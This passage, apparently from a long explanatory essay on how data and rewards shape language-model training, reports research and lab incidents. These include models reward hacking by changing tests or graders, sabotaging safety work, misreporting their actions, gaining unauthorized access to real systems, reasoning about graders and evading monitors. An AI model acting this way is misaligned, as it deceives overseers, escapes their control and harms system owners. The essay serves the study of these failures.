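Those programs were a finished dataset written by another model. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found the same effect in reinforcement learning, where the model produces the bad examples itself. They taught a model facts about reward hacks, then trained it in real coding environments where those hacks earned reward. The model learned to hack, and at about the same point in training it began to misbehave in other ways, including trying to sabotage safety work. In *Reinforcement Learning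 Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues take the timing as evidence that the model had changed as a whole, rather than just learning a new behavior.

The reward function explains the hacking but not the sabotage, which earned no reward on the coding tasks. The sabotage must come from how the model generalized from its hacks, which is the kind of failure that the data-as-specification view describes best.

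MacDiarmid and colleagues then gave the model ordinary safety training, with rewards based on human preferences in chat-like conversations. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that this removed the misalignment on tests that resembled chats, but that up to 70% of it remained on some tests in which the model worked as an agent.

### One sentence in the prompt

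MacDiarmid and colleagues got better results by making a small change to the prompts, telling the model during training that reward hacking was allowed. Tan and colleagues and Wichers and colleagues had introduced this technique, called inoculation prompting, earlier that year. The model still learned to hack, but its misalignment elsewhere fell by 75 to 90%, even though the test prompts didn't contain the permission. Anthropic has started to use the technique in training its Claude models.

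MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that the model has learned from pretraining text to associate cheating with bad character, and that permission to cheat in the prompt breaks this association. One can put this idea in Bayesian terms, as Korbak and colleagues did with KL penalties. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the odds are initially 1 to 1,000 that the assistant is untrustworthy. An untrustworthy assistant hacks 90% of the time whatever the prompt says. A trustworthy one hacks 1% of the time without permission and 50% of the time with it. Each hack multiplies the odds that the assistant is untrustworthy by 90 if the prompt gave no permission, and by only 1.8 if it did. After three hacks without permission, the odds are 729 to 1 that the assistant is untrustworthy, whereas after three with permission they are still about 170 to 1 that it is trustworthy.

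Gradient descent doesn't carry out this calculation, but the example shows how a model can learn different things from the same hacks with the same scores. By Hubinger's 2020 definition, the reward function is equally misaligned with and without the permission, because the optimal policy hacks in both cases. The difference between the two cases appears only if the data include the prompt for each attempt as well as the program and its score.

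The permission can also lead the model to tie its bad behaviour to the prompt instead of dropping it. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, on the insecure programs with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in front of every example. At test time, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers when it received harmless instructions such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The same instructions had no such effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on a version trained on secure code.

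In another test, the training data included 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography without naming him. When researchers asked the trained model for its name in the format of those examples, it claimed to be Hitler 31% of the time. When they added the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training, nine out of ten models almost never did so. When they used that prompt again at test time, nearly every answer named Hitler, and even the opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, often produced the same answer. When told to be funny when roleplaying, some of the models never claimed to be Hitler, while others did so up to 90% of the time. These models differed only in their random seeds, so the training data, even with the prompts included, didn't determine how each model would react to a new prompt.

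Diluting bad examples with good ones can also hide misalignment from tests that use ordinary questions. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure programs and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure programs, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to general questions were misaligned. When the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, which resembles the programming examples, the rate rose to 25%. With that prompt, the rate was 22.3% even when only 20% of the examples were insecure programs.

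### Honest answers that taught hacking

Azarbal and colleagues (2025), in *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, instead changed the prompt that accompanied good behaviour. Their task closely resembles the coding example with faulty tests. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote short programs with the tests visible in its prompt. One test in each problem was wrong, so only a program that special-cased that test could pass them all.

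1. The model wrote its attempts under a leading prompt, which told it to pass the tests even if it had to special-case them and warned that it would otherwise get no reward. It hacked 28% of the time.
2. The researchers drew ten attempts at each problem and selected honest ones. A language model screened them for hacks, and the researchers also checked by hand, removing two or three that the screen had missed. This left 146 honest solutions.
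3. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these solutions, once with the leading prompt still attached and once without it.

They then tested both versions on new problems of the same kind. The version that kept the leading prompt hacked less than before, as expected after training on honest solutions, but the version without it hacked significantly more. The version without the prompt hacked almost as often as a model trained entirely on hacks with the leading prompt attached. A reader objected that this comparison is misleading because the model trained on hacks may have learned mainly to follow the instruction.

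Both versions trained on the same solutions, all honest, so a developer who checked only the programs would have found nothing wrong. However, the solutions also included the reasoning that the model wrote before each program. The model mentioned the tests in half of these passages, said in 32% that it intended to pass them, and noted in 20% that one of the tests was wrong. In one passage, it considered adding a workaround for the wrong expected results and then decided to write the correct logic first.

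Another possible cause is subliminal learning, in which a model picks up traits from text that shows no visible sign of them. This is thought to work best between models with the same origin, so Azarbal and colleagues trained other OpenAI models on the same 146 solutions without the leading prompt. After training, GPT-4o hacked more, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already hacked often, hacked less. But all of them hacked more than when they were trained with the leading prompt. The effect therefore wasn't purely subliminal, although it was strongest in GPT-4o-mini.

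The researchers tried only this coding task and a multiple-choice version of it. They didn't train a model on the programs without the reasoning, which would be the most direct test of their explanation. They also think this mechanism is almost certainly not why today's leading models hack. A commenter on *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* said the training and test conditions were not really the same, because the researchers removed all the hacks from the training set but didn't stop the model from writing them in the test.

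Dropping the prompt also made the training off-policy, even though GPT-4o-mini was learning from its own words. The prompt is part of the situation in which a policy acts, so the model wrote the solutions in one situation and trained on them in another. The standard correction would weight each solution by

P(solution | neutral prompt) / P(solution | leading prompt).

Suppose 32% of the honest solutions state an intention to pass the tests under the leading prompt, but only 8% would do so under a neutral one (the 8% is invented). Solutions with that statement should then count a quarter as much, and the others about 1.35 times as much. On average, these weights would remove the extra talk of passing tests from the training signal.

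The correction requires both the prompt under which the model wrote each solution and the prompt attached to it in training. A dataset with only the training prompt looks complete but omits the prompt that produced each solution. The scored data would have to include that original prompt, which is part of the data-generating process.

Dubiński and colleagues describe a later experiment in which Azarbal and colleagues swapped the prompts in the opposite direction. The model wrote its attempts under prompts that discouraged misbehaviour, then trained on them as if the prompts had permitted it. This taught models to resist misbehaving even when they had permission.

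### The model's own answers and another model's

In the runs where MacDiarmid and colleagues prevented misalignment, the model wrote its attempts under the same permissive prompt that it trained with. They also tried adding the permission afterwards, by rewriting finished episodes and fine-tuning on them, but the resulting model was still misaligned, especially on tests with agents.

Dubiński and colleagues used a simpler task to look for the reason. They prompted GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions and to handle everything else truthfully. Both models answered the same questions, and another model filtered the answers to keep only confident falsehoods. For example, GPT-4.1 claimed that Mars is the eleventh planet from the Sun, and Qwen claimed that it is the 47th. They then trained each model on either its own 6,000 false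 answers or the other's, with the prompt attached.

Training a model on an unfiltered sample of its own answers would hardly change it, so the researchers also discarded every answer containing a word that began with the letter "a". They repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, another open model, and with other kinds of bad answers. The table shows how often the trained models gave misaligned answers to general questions when the prompt repeated or resembled the training prompt.

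| Model and training data | Own answers | Another model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, false trivia | 11.6% | 21.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, false trivia | 2.1% | 18.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, false trivia | 15.1% | 16.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, false trivia, different filter | 2.3% | 11.5% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code for a class | 0% | 8.0% |
| GPT-4.1, bad security advice for a workshop | 0% | 11.6% |

Training on its own answers helped GPT-4.1 somewhat on trivia and DeepSeek-V3.1 a great deal. Qwen3-32B didn't benefit in the comparison with either model, and in the one with GPT-4.1 the rates were 12.0% and 12.1%. It did benefit when the researchers replaced the rule about the letter "a" with one that discarded answers that were short or contained the word "was".

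Dubiński and colleagues attribute this to the new filter making GPT-4.1's answers more foreign to Qwen. But Qwen's misalignment after training on GPT-4.1's answers hardly changed (12.1% and 11.5%), while after training on its own answers it fell from 12.0% to 2.3%. The filter's effect on Qwen's own answers seems a better explanation. If a fraction f of a model's answers passes a filter, the distribution of those that pass has a KL divergence of log(1/f) from the model's original distribution. In a sample, 22% of Qwen's answers passed the filter for the letter "a" and 45% passed the new one, which gives divergences of about 1.5 and 0.8. Qwen's own answers were therefore closer to its normal output when training on them reduced its misalignment.

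A further experiment supports this reading. Five models answered the same questions, and the researchers sorted the answers into five groups, from most to least probable under the learner. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate of misaligned answers was 0.2% after training on the first group, 8.7% after training on the fourth, and 7.4% after training on the last. Qwen's rate rose from 2.7% to 15.8% over the first four groups. The same 6,000 answers can therefore be nearly on-policy for one model and far off-policy for another.

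Training a model on its own bad answers can still make it misaligned more generally if the prompts aren't suitable. When GPT-4.1 was trained on unrequested bad security advice, 77% of its later answers to general questions were misaligned if it had written the advice itself, and 56% if Qwen had written it. The effect seems to depend on whether the prompt already makes the bad answer likely for that learner. If it does, the learner can fit the answer with little change to its general behaviour.

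Dubiński and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning on a fixed set of answers. They say they haven't tested full reinforcement learning, in which a change in the model's character could affect its next batch of answers.

### Reasoning that no one graded

In many training runs, the model writes its reasoning first and the grader sees only the final answer. That was the arrangement in MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiments. The policy gradient nevertheless applies the same reward to everything the model wrote:

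R × ∇(log P(reasoning) + log P(answer, given the reasoning)).

When an honest program receives a reward of 0.8, training also reinforces the reasoning that preceded it, including a passage that considers cheating. The developer neither wrote nor judged that passage. It is part of the data in the sense that it helps determine the trained model, but it doesn't describe anything the developer wants.

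Turner, who had suggested that perfect labels might still produce bad generalization, took the result on hacking as support for his view that reward strengthens the computations that led to it. A commenter distinguished the claim that training makes the written reasoning more frequent, which the experiment supports, from the claim that training strengthens whatever computation inside the network produced the answer. The gradient points towards whatever change most easily makes the recorded words more probable, and that could involve a different computation from the one that produced them. The commenter thought the second claim was probably true to a large extent, but the experiment didn't test it directly.

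Including reasoning in the training data can also reduce misalignment. In Dubiński and colleagues' trivia experiment, the reasoning often contained an innocent explanation for the false answer, such as that the user wanted one. DeepSeek-V3.1 was trained on answers that Qwen had produced with reasoning switched on. When the training data included this reasoning, 3.1% of DeepSeek's answers to the general questions were misaligned under the original prompt, compared with 6.3% when the researchers removed the reasoning and kept the answers.

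The paper also compares both figures with the 18.4% from the earlier run on Qwen's answers, but that run used answers of at most eight words, while the runs with reasoning used longer ones. The comparison between 3.1% and 6.3% is cleaner and shows a smaller benefit. In the reverse experiment, Qwen gained nothing from training on DeepSeek's reasoning, and its rate was 17.0%.

Azarbal and colleagues' honest programs came with reasoning about passing tests, and the false trivia came with reasoning about obeying a harmless request. Every example within each dataset received the same grade, yet in both cases the reasoning moved the model away from what the answers alone would have taught it. A developer who reviews only final answers therefore checks only part of what the model will learn from. The reasoning may not always be a reliable record of why the model acted, but training reinforces it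 along with the answer.

### Whose answers work best in preference training

The experiments described so far measured bad behaviour. In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) measured the quality of answers instead. They used DPO to test whether a model learns more from comparisons between its own answers or between answers from elsewhere. The same automatic judge ranked the answers in every run, so the standard of quality was constant.

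Three models were trained for two rounds. The table shows how often each model's answers beat reference answers on a standard test, as a percentage corrected for length.

| Training | Llama-3 8B | Zephyr 7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| One round on others' answers | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| One round on its own answers | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Two rounds on others' answers | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
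| Others' answers, then its own | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |

Llama-3 learned more from its own answers throughout and did best with two rounds of them (44.5). Zephyr did better with others' answers at first and with its own after that. Phi-2, the smallest of the three, got slightly worse when it trained on its own answers from the start.

Sun and colleagues propose that alignment has two stages. A model first needs varied answers to learn the preferences, then high-quality answers to refine them. They identify a model's stage by estimating whether the outside answers or the model's own are closer to the kind of text the judge prefers.

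Online training therefore does not always have the advantage that Swamy and colleagues found for summaries. For a given judge, the better source of data depends on the starting policy. A developer can have a complete record of the scored data a model trained on and still not know whether those data were a good choice for that model.

### Changing only the reward

Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI ran the most direct test of the reward's contribution. They wanted to know whether good behaviour rewarded in one setting would spread to others, as reward hacking had. They generated realistic conversations in twelve fields, such as law, education and health. Each conversation came with criteria for a good answer that targeted one of fifteen traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm. These conversations replaced 5% of the usual reinforcement learning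 data. A baseline model trained on the usual data alone, with the same amount of computing.

The model with the new conversations did better than the baseline on 44 of 53 alignment and helpfulness tests that the researchers hadn't used in training. Across all 53, it scored an average of 9.1 percentage points higher. It did significantly better on 30 tests and significantly worse on three.

A third model trained on the same conversations in the same proportion, but its reward was for general helpfulness and following instructions instead of the original criteria. On ten representative tests, it showed no significant improvement over the baseline, while the model trained with the original criteria improved significantly on seven.

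This resembles the comparison of reward functions A and B, which differed only in their score for special-casing. Both runs answered the same prompts, so the reward mattered and the prompts alone can't be the specification. But the runs also wrote different answers once their policies began to diverge, so by the end their scored data differed in both answers and scores. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two differences.

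The reward function alone doesn't explain how far the improvement spread. In another run, where all of the new conversations were about health, the resulting model did better than the baseline on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, by an average of 11.3 points. On programming tasks that can't be solved honestly, it scored 0.400 for avoiding reward hacking, compared with 0.136 for the baseline. Criteria for medical conversations don't specify a score for a special-cased program, so it's unclear what this reward would favour in programming. The improvement must come from how the model generalized, which again fits the data-as-specification view.

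The new model also refused more often than the baseline, at 23.9% versus 13.2% of requests on the alignment tests and 2.7% versus 1.5% of everyday requests. On the questions that both models answered, the new model still did better on 19 of 20 tests, so refusals don't explain most of the gain.

The model also became better at software engineering, scoring 30.5% on a difficult benchmark compared with 23.4% for the baseline. The researchers cite this as evidence that the training did not harm its abilities. But it isn't obvious why conversations about honesty and caution should improve programming, and some of the difference may be chance variation between training runs. The error bars on the alignment tests cover variation between test questions, not between runs.

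### What later training leaves in place

The small agents in mazes kept preferences from earlier goals. Researchers at OpenAI ran two experiments to test for similar effects in language models and got different results.

Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned two models on the same harmful medical advice, one that had completed the reinforcement learning on beneficial traits and one that had had no reinforcement learning. Both gave worse medical answers afterwards, but the damage spread much less in the model trained on beneficial traits. Its score on a set of questions about the model's own goals and preferences fell by 0.07, while the other model's fell by 0.46.

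The same bad examples therefore had very different effects on the two models, so they can't alone be the specification of what the models became. It isn't clear what protected the first model. The comparison model had no reinforcement learning, so the researchers say a long run of it on ordinary tasks might give the same protection.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes the opposite order, in which models train on text about good and bad AI systems before reinforcement learning. Midtraining is training on documents between pretraining and the later stages. Tice and colleagues had found that midtraining smaller models on stories about misaligned AI systems made them choose misaligned actions more often, while stories about aligned systems made them choose aligned ones. The worry is that a model learns from such stories how an AI is expected to behave.

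The OpenAI researchers began with a pretrained model about the size of the company's o4-mini reasoning model. They trained one copy on 230,000 documents, about 340 million tokens, in which AI systems chose the aligned action. They trained another on the same number of documents in which AI systems chose the misaligned action, and a third copy skipped this stage. All three then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions, with no safety training.

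On multiple-choice questions like the scenarios in the documents, the models ranked in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller than in Tice and colleagues' experiments. On most tests with open conversation, whether the documents had shown good or bad behaviour made little difference. The model trained on aligned documents was less likely to blackmail someone in a test scenario, while the model trained on misaligned documents did better on a test of concern for people's long-term well-being. On tests in which the models acted as agents, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

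The models trained on either kind of document did at least as well as the third model on every conversational test. OpenAI suggests that training on any documents about alignment may have made the subject more prominent to the models, regardless of what the AI systems in the stories did. A specification made of examples would not work this way, because the two sets of documents showed opposite choices.

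Alignment scores also rose during reinforcement learning on all but one of the conversational tests, although that training rewarded only correct answers to problems in mathematics, coding and reasoning. The researchers conclude that further reinforcement learning had more influence than the documents. This limits how much of a model's final behaviour a developer can specify through the starting policy. The limit may apply only to these documents, since the researchers tried only fictional scenarios, inserted at a single point in training. They suggest that examples of aligned behaviour, or documents mixed into pretraining, might have longer-lasting effects.

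## Observations from frontier training runs

In an experiment, researchers can train a second model with one thing changed. Companies rarely do this with frontier runs, the large-scale training of their most capable models, and they publish little of the data these runs produce. Evidence about these runs comes from tests of the models, developers' own reports, and the changes developers make when something goes wrong.

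### Cheating, and reasoning about the grader

METR, a non-profit organization that tests AI systems, gave models from several developers tasks in programming and AI research. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that instead of solving the tasks, some of the models changed the tests or the scoring code, or got hold of the existing solution that the scorer used to check their work. The models showed that they knew users didn't want this, and they disavowed cheating when asked.

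METR concluded that the models seemed misaligned with the user's goals, since they evidently understood those goals. The evidence that they understood the goals is stronger than the evidence that they were misaligned. Training that rewarded loopholes could also produce a model that can describe what the user wants and cheats anyway, whether or not it has goals of its own. METR could not tell from its tests which rewards the models had received.

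Telling a model what its user wants may not stop it from reward hacking. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports a hacking rate of 80% on one task with the original prompt. The rate was 95% when the model was asked to use only methods that the task's designer likely intended, though the increase could be due to chance.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that studies deception by AI systems, published a joint study of models that pursue hidden aims. One finding was a rise in evaluation awareness, meaning that a model's written reasoning mentions that it is probably in a test. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports a rise from 1–2% to 20.6%, with the higher figure coming from experimental models after reinforcement learning. Hobbhahn, who works at Apollo, also describes models that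 search for files with names like "grader.py" and reason about "what the grader wants".

He ties the lower figure to Claude Sonnet 3.7, an Anthropic model, so the gap between the two numbers could reflect differences between the companies as well as any effect of training. OpenAI has reported that this kind of reasoning became more common in o3 and newer OpenAI models during reinforcement learning focused on capabilities, across diverse environments.

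In *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, the researchers first explained this observation by supposing that the model wanted to find out whether it was in an alignment test or whether a scenario was real. That explanation became doubtful because neither question seemed especially important to the model. They also used a small test to compare how the model responded to hints about reward and to direct instructions. As training went on, the model leaned more towards the hints.

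A model's written reasoning alone can't establish that it is seeking reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) therefore instil opposite beliefs in a model about what a grader prefers and measure how far its behaviour shifts to match. According to Apollo Research, the average shift was 33% in gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, and 86% in a version that researchers had trained to hack its rewards.

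The model's behaviour is difficult to describe without referring to objectives. Its beliefs and its tendency to act on them both come from training, which is consistent with the data-as-specification view, but predicting its behaviour requires saying what it thinks the grader rewards. The researchers produced the stronger effect deliberately, so it shows that reinforcement learning can cause the effect, not how often frontier runs do.

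METR inferred a related motive in August 2026, when it investigated misconduct by OpenAI agents in a test. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* summarizes METR's finding that the agents seemed mainly motivated to understand how the test's scorer worked. METR has also asked AI companies to log such incidents and investigate the worst of them. According to The Decoder, it wants the companies to find out which "motives" were behind the misbehaviour and how training and deployment produced them.

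### Repairing a run

In February 2026, Anthropic was training Claude Mythos Preview when the model began to write notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies. Some training prompts did mention a reviewer, but the model also wrote such notes where nobody had mentioned one. It was also gaming a reward for honesty by piling on disclaimers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company threw away three days of training, changed the environments and resumed from an earlier copy of the model. (An environment is a task together with its tools and its scoring.)

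Deleting the bad examples would have been a complete repair with a fixed dataset, but probably not here, because the earlier copy of the model would have faced the same tasks and rewards and could have learned the same tricks again. Anthropic had to restore the policy and also change the training process that had degraded it.

By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them. It also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Developers try to avoid this because a model could learn to hide its real reasoning. In April the company froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration, and readmitted those only after they were fixed.

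Since then, Anthropic has required rewards and environments to conform to "an agreed specification". The example it gives is a safeguard against accidentally training on the chain of thought, so this specification seems to govern how engineers build environments rather than how Claude should behave.

OpenAI made the same mistake. In some runs, the models grading attempts could see the reasoning, and OpenAI says this affected several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear sign that their reasoning had become harder to monitor but couldn't rule out subtler effects. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with that analysis. At both companies, the actual reward function differed from the one the developers thought they had written.

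A flawed reward can also affect models trained after the run that used it. OpenAI had a reward model that gave higher scores to answers mentioning goblins and similar creatures. As MIRI recounts, the models trained on those scores learned to mention creatures. OpenAI then fine-tuned new models on a finished dataset of their answers, and the new models learned the habit too. Someone who had only that dataset could see the goblins but could not tell why they were there.

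### Pauses and new conditions

Anthropic paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks in the summer of 2026, after Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests. The company said it needed time to deploy real-time monitoring and strengthen the sandboxes, the isolated computers on which models work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Most of the training had resumed by the end of August.

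The new monitor is a classifier meant to detect attempts to escape or probe the environment. Anthropic says it modified the classifier to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it, but does not explain how. The incentive comes from the weights in the policy gradient. Suppose the coding model's average reward is 0.8, and a monitor catches some special-cased programs but misses others, which earn 1.0. If caught programs score 0, their weight is 0 − 0.8 = −0.8, while missed ones have a weight of 1.0 − 0.8 = +0.2. If the developer instead drops caught programs from the batch, their weight is 0.

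The difference between the two weights, which favours cheating that the monitor misses, is therefore 1.0 with the penalty and 0.2 without it. But dropping the caught programs also removes the direct pressure against them. Penalising caught programs changes the reward and dropping them changes the data, and the two methods select for different behaviour even with the same monitor and attempts.

For two weeks in August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it gathered "more evidence of alignment" from smaller training runs and evaluations. Smaller runs are weak evidence about rare behaviour, because such behaviour may never occur in a run with few attempts.

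On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. A safety case is an evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough, like those used in the aviation and nuclear industries. OpenAI says it is working towards this aim because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee.

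The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* says OpenAI's guidelines include manual and automated review of training datasets, graders tuned to penalize hacking, and graders that can't see the model's reasoning. Developers should also track whether models recognize tests, and set thresholds beyond which training may not continue. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, AI agents should find and repair flawed environments. A colleague who did not work on the main argument writes a dissenting report on each safety case, and any senior leader who reviews the case can veto the run.

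Penalizing hacks brings back the problem in the calculation above, because a grader can only penalize the hacks it detects. This supports OpenAI's demand that developers also keep the model's reasoning away from graders. Training then puts no direct pressure on the model to disguise its reasoning, which remains a source of evidence.

OpenAI has since withheld GPT-6.1 Astra over alignment. The model was worse than its predecessor at telling users honestly what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI hopes to run more reinforcement learning on the same base model. That plan would keep the pretrained starting policy and replace the training that followed. In November, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it now requires safety cases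 and stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

### What the fixes edit

Most of these repairs change environments and rewards, which are part of the process that generates the data. In practice, developers focus on getting that process right. They read the scored data to find faults, but they seldom repair a run by correcting individual scores. Even OpenAI's dataset review is largely about finding flawed environments.

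Developers add to the training data as well as removing faults from it. Jagadeesh and colleagues mixed conversations about truthfulness and caution into OpenAI's training as new environments with their own rewards. Anthropic relies more on a stated goal, a written constitution that guides Claude's training. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* contrasts the two approaches and notes that nobody has directly compared them.

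Some evidence suggests that a limit stated in a prompt has less effect once the model has added turns of its own. Anthropic replayed parts of an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 had gone outside its task, and added a reminder of what was in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it read, and in 40% when three of its own turns came in between. By then, the model's own recent behaviour had become a larger part of what it was responding to.

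Anthropic and OpenAI judge whether a repair has worked by testing the model in situations outside the training set, so they also rely on a standard for good behaviour that is separate from the rewards and the data. When a model fails that standard, they change the training process. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua similarly separate the requirements a learner trains on from those it must also satisfy.

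### Whether the repairs identify the cause

To test its suspicion that faulty environments lead to wider misbehaviour, Anthropic trained a large model on 80 real environments that earlier models had hacked or that reviewers had found hackable. In simulations, the model was willing to tamper with its own reward function and to do harmful things to finish a task. The same model before this training, and several public Claude models, didn't misbehave to the same degree.

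This extends the earlier finding by MacDiarmid and colleagues that hacking can spread into other misconduct. Tampering with the reward function is also closer than special-casing tests to what Turner means by valuing reward, though a model may tamper merely to finish a task. The comparison shows that the extra training changed the model. A comparison with a model trained for as long on repaired versions of the 80 environments would isolate the effect of the faults, but Anthropic doesn't describe one.

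Anthropic found its actual incidents harder to explain. It searched its models and training data but could not find a single root cause of what it calls biased reasoning, a tendency to interpret evidence in ways that justify carrying on. The tendency appeared in reinforcement learning transcripts but did not become more frequent over the runs, which suggests that the environments weren't directly rewarding it. Adding more alignment environments still reduced it. A developer can therefore reduce a fault without knowing which data, if any, caused it.

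The models' own explanations were unreliable. In July, Anthropic said that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of a simulation, as it repeatedly wrote in its reasoning. Anthropic later withdrew this claim as too strong. Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown the evidence from one incident piece by piece, judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgment in its reasoning for about 1% of its actions.

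Anthropic then edited the record to strengthen the evidence and let the model continue. The model wrote more often that its surroundings might be real, but didn't change its behaviour significantly. It mostly stopped only when a message explicitly stated that the system was on the public internet. When asked about possible harm, it acknowledged some in 27% of answers when told the answer was a private note, and in 13% otherwise. Anthropic found no evidence that the model knew its reasoning was misleading, so the study does not establish what the model believed.

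### What outsiders can check

Anthropic needed AI models to read its own records. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed one incident, and a later search covered about 481 million. People outside the company can read only the few transcripts it releases. They usually can't see the environments, the scores or the intermediate versions of a model, so they can't work out whether a behaviour came from the starting policy, the rewards or chance.

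Outside assessors have begun to get more access to frontier training runs. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. thezvi sets out the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months, with access to selected training data, model versions and records of changes to training. They will first assess the claim that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers. OpenAI can ask them to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. thezvi objects that this falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

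OpenAI has also proposed that companies prove their safeguards adequate before a model passes an agreed capability threshold. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (December 1, 2026), OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the continuation of a text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity would therefore reflect the pretrained model more than what reinforcement learning adds. OpenAI has published its own perplexity values, but they come from internal code, and outsiders can't verify them.
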